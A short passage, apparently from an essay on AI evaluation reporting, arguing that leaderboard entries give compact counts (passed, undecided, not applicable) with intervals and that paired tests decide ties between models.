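The obvious objection is that nobody will read a page of figures for each of 30 models on a leaderboard. People sort by one column, and a longer report can bury the important number as easily as a short one can leave it out. The objection is fair as far as the layout goes, but the information that matters most is short. A leaderboard entry for Model A could be:

> 78/110 passed (71%; 55–89%), 8 undecided, 90 N/A

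This report is no longer than the poor one. Its four counts let readers calculate the pass rate under each of the four counting rules, as well as the applicability rate, the decision coverage and the worst-case bounds. Details common to all the models, such as the counting rule and the judge's name and settings, can appear once above the table. The judge's sensitivity and specificity belong in each model's row if the evaluators measured them separately for each model, since they can differ between models. Each entry should link to the full report, which anyone deciding whether to let Model A pay bills will need.

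When ranking models, Ayyagari recommends treating adjacent models as tied if a paired test can't separate them. He warns against only checking whether their intervals overlap, which finds too many ties because it ignores that both models faced the same prompts. But a paired test needs scenarios that applied to both models, so a leaderboard should use scenarios that apply to every model.
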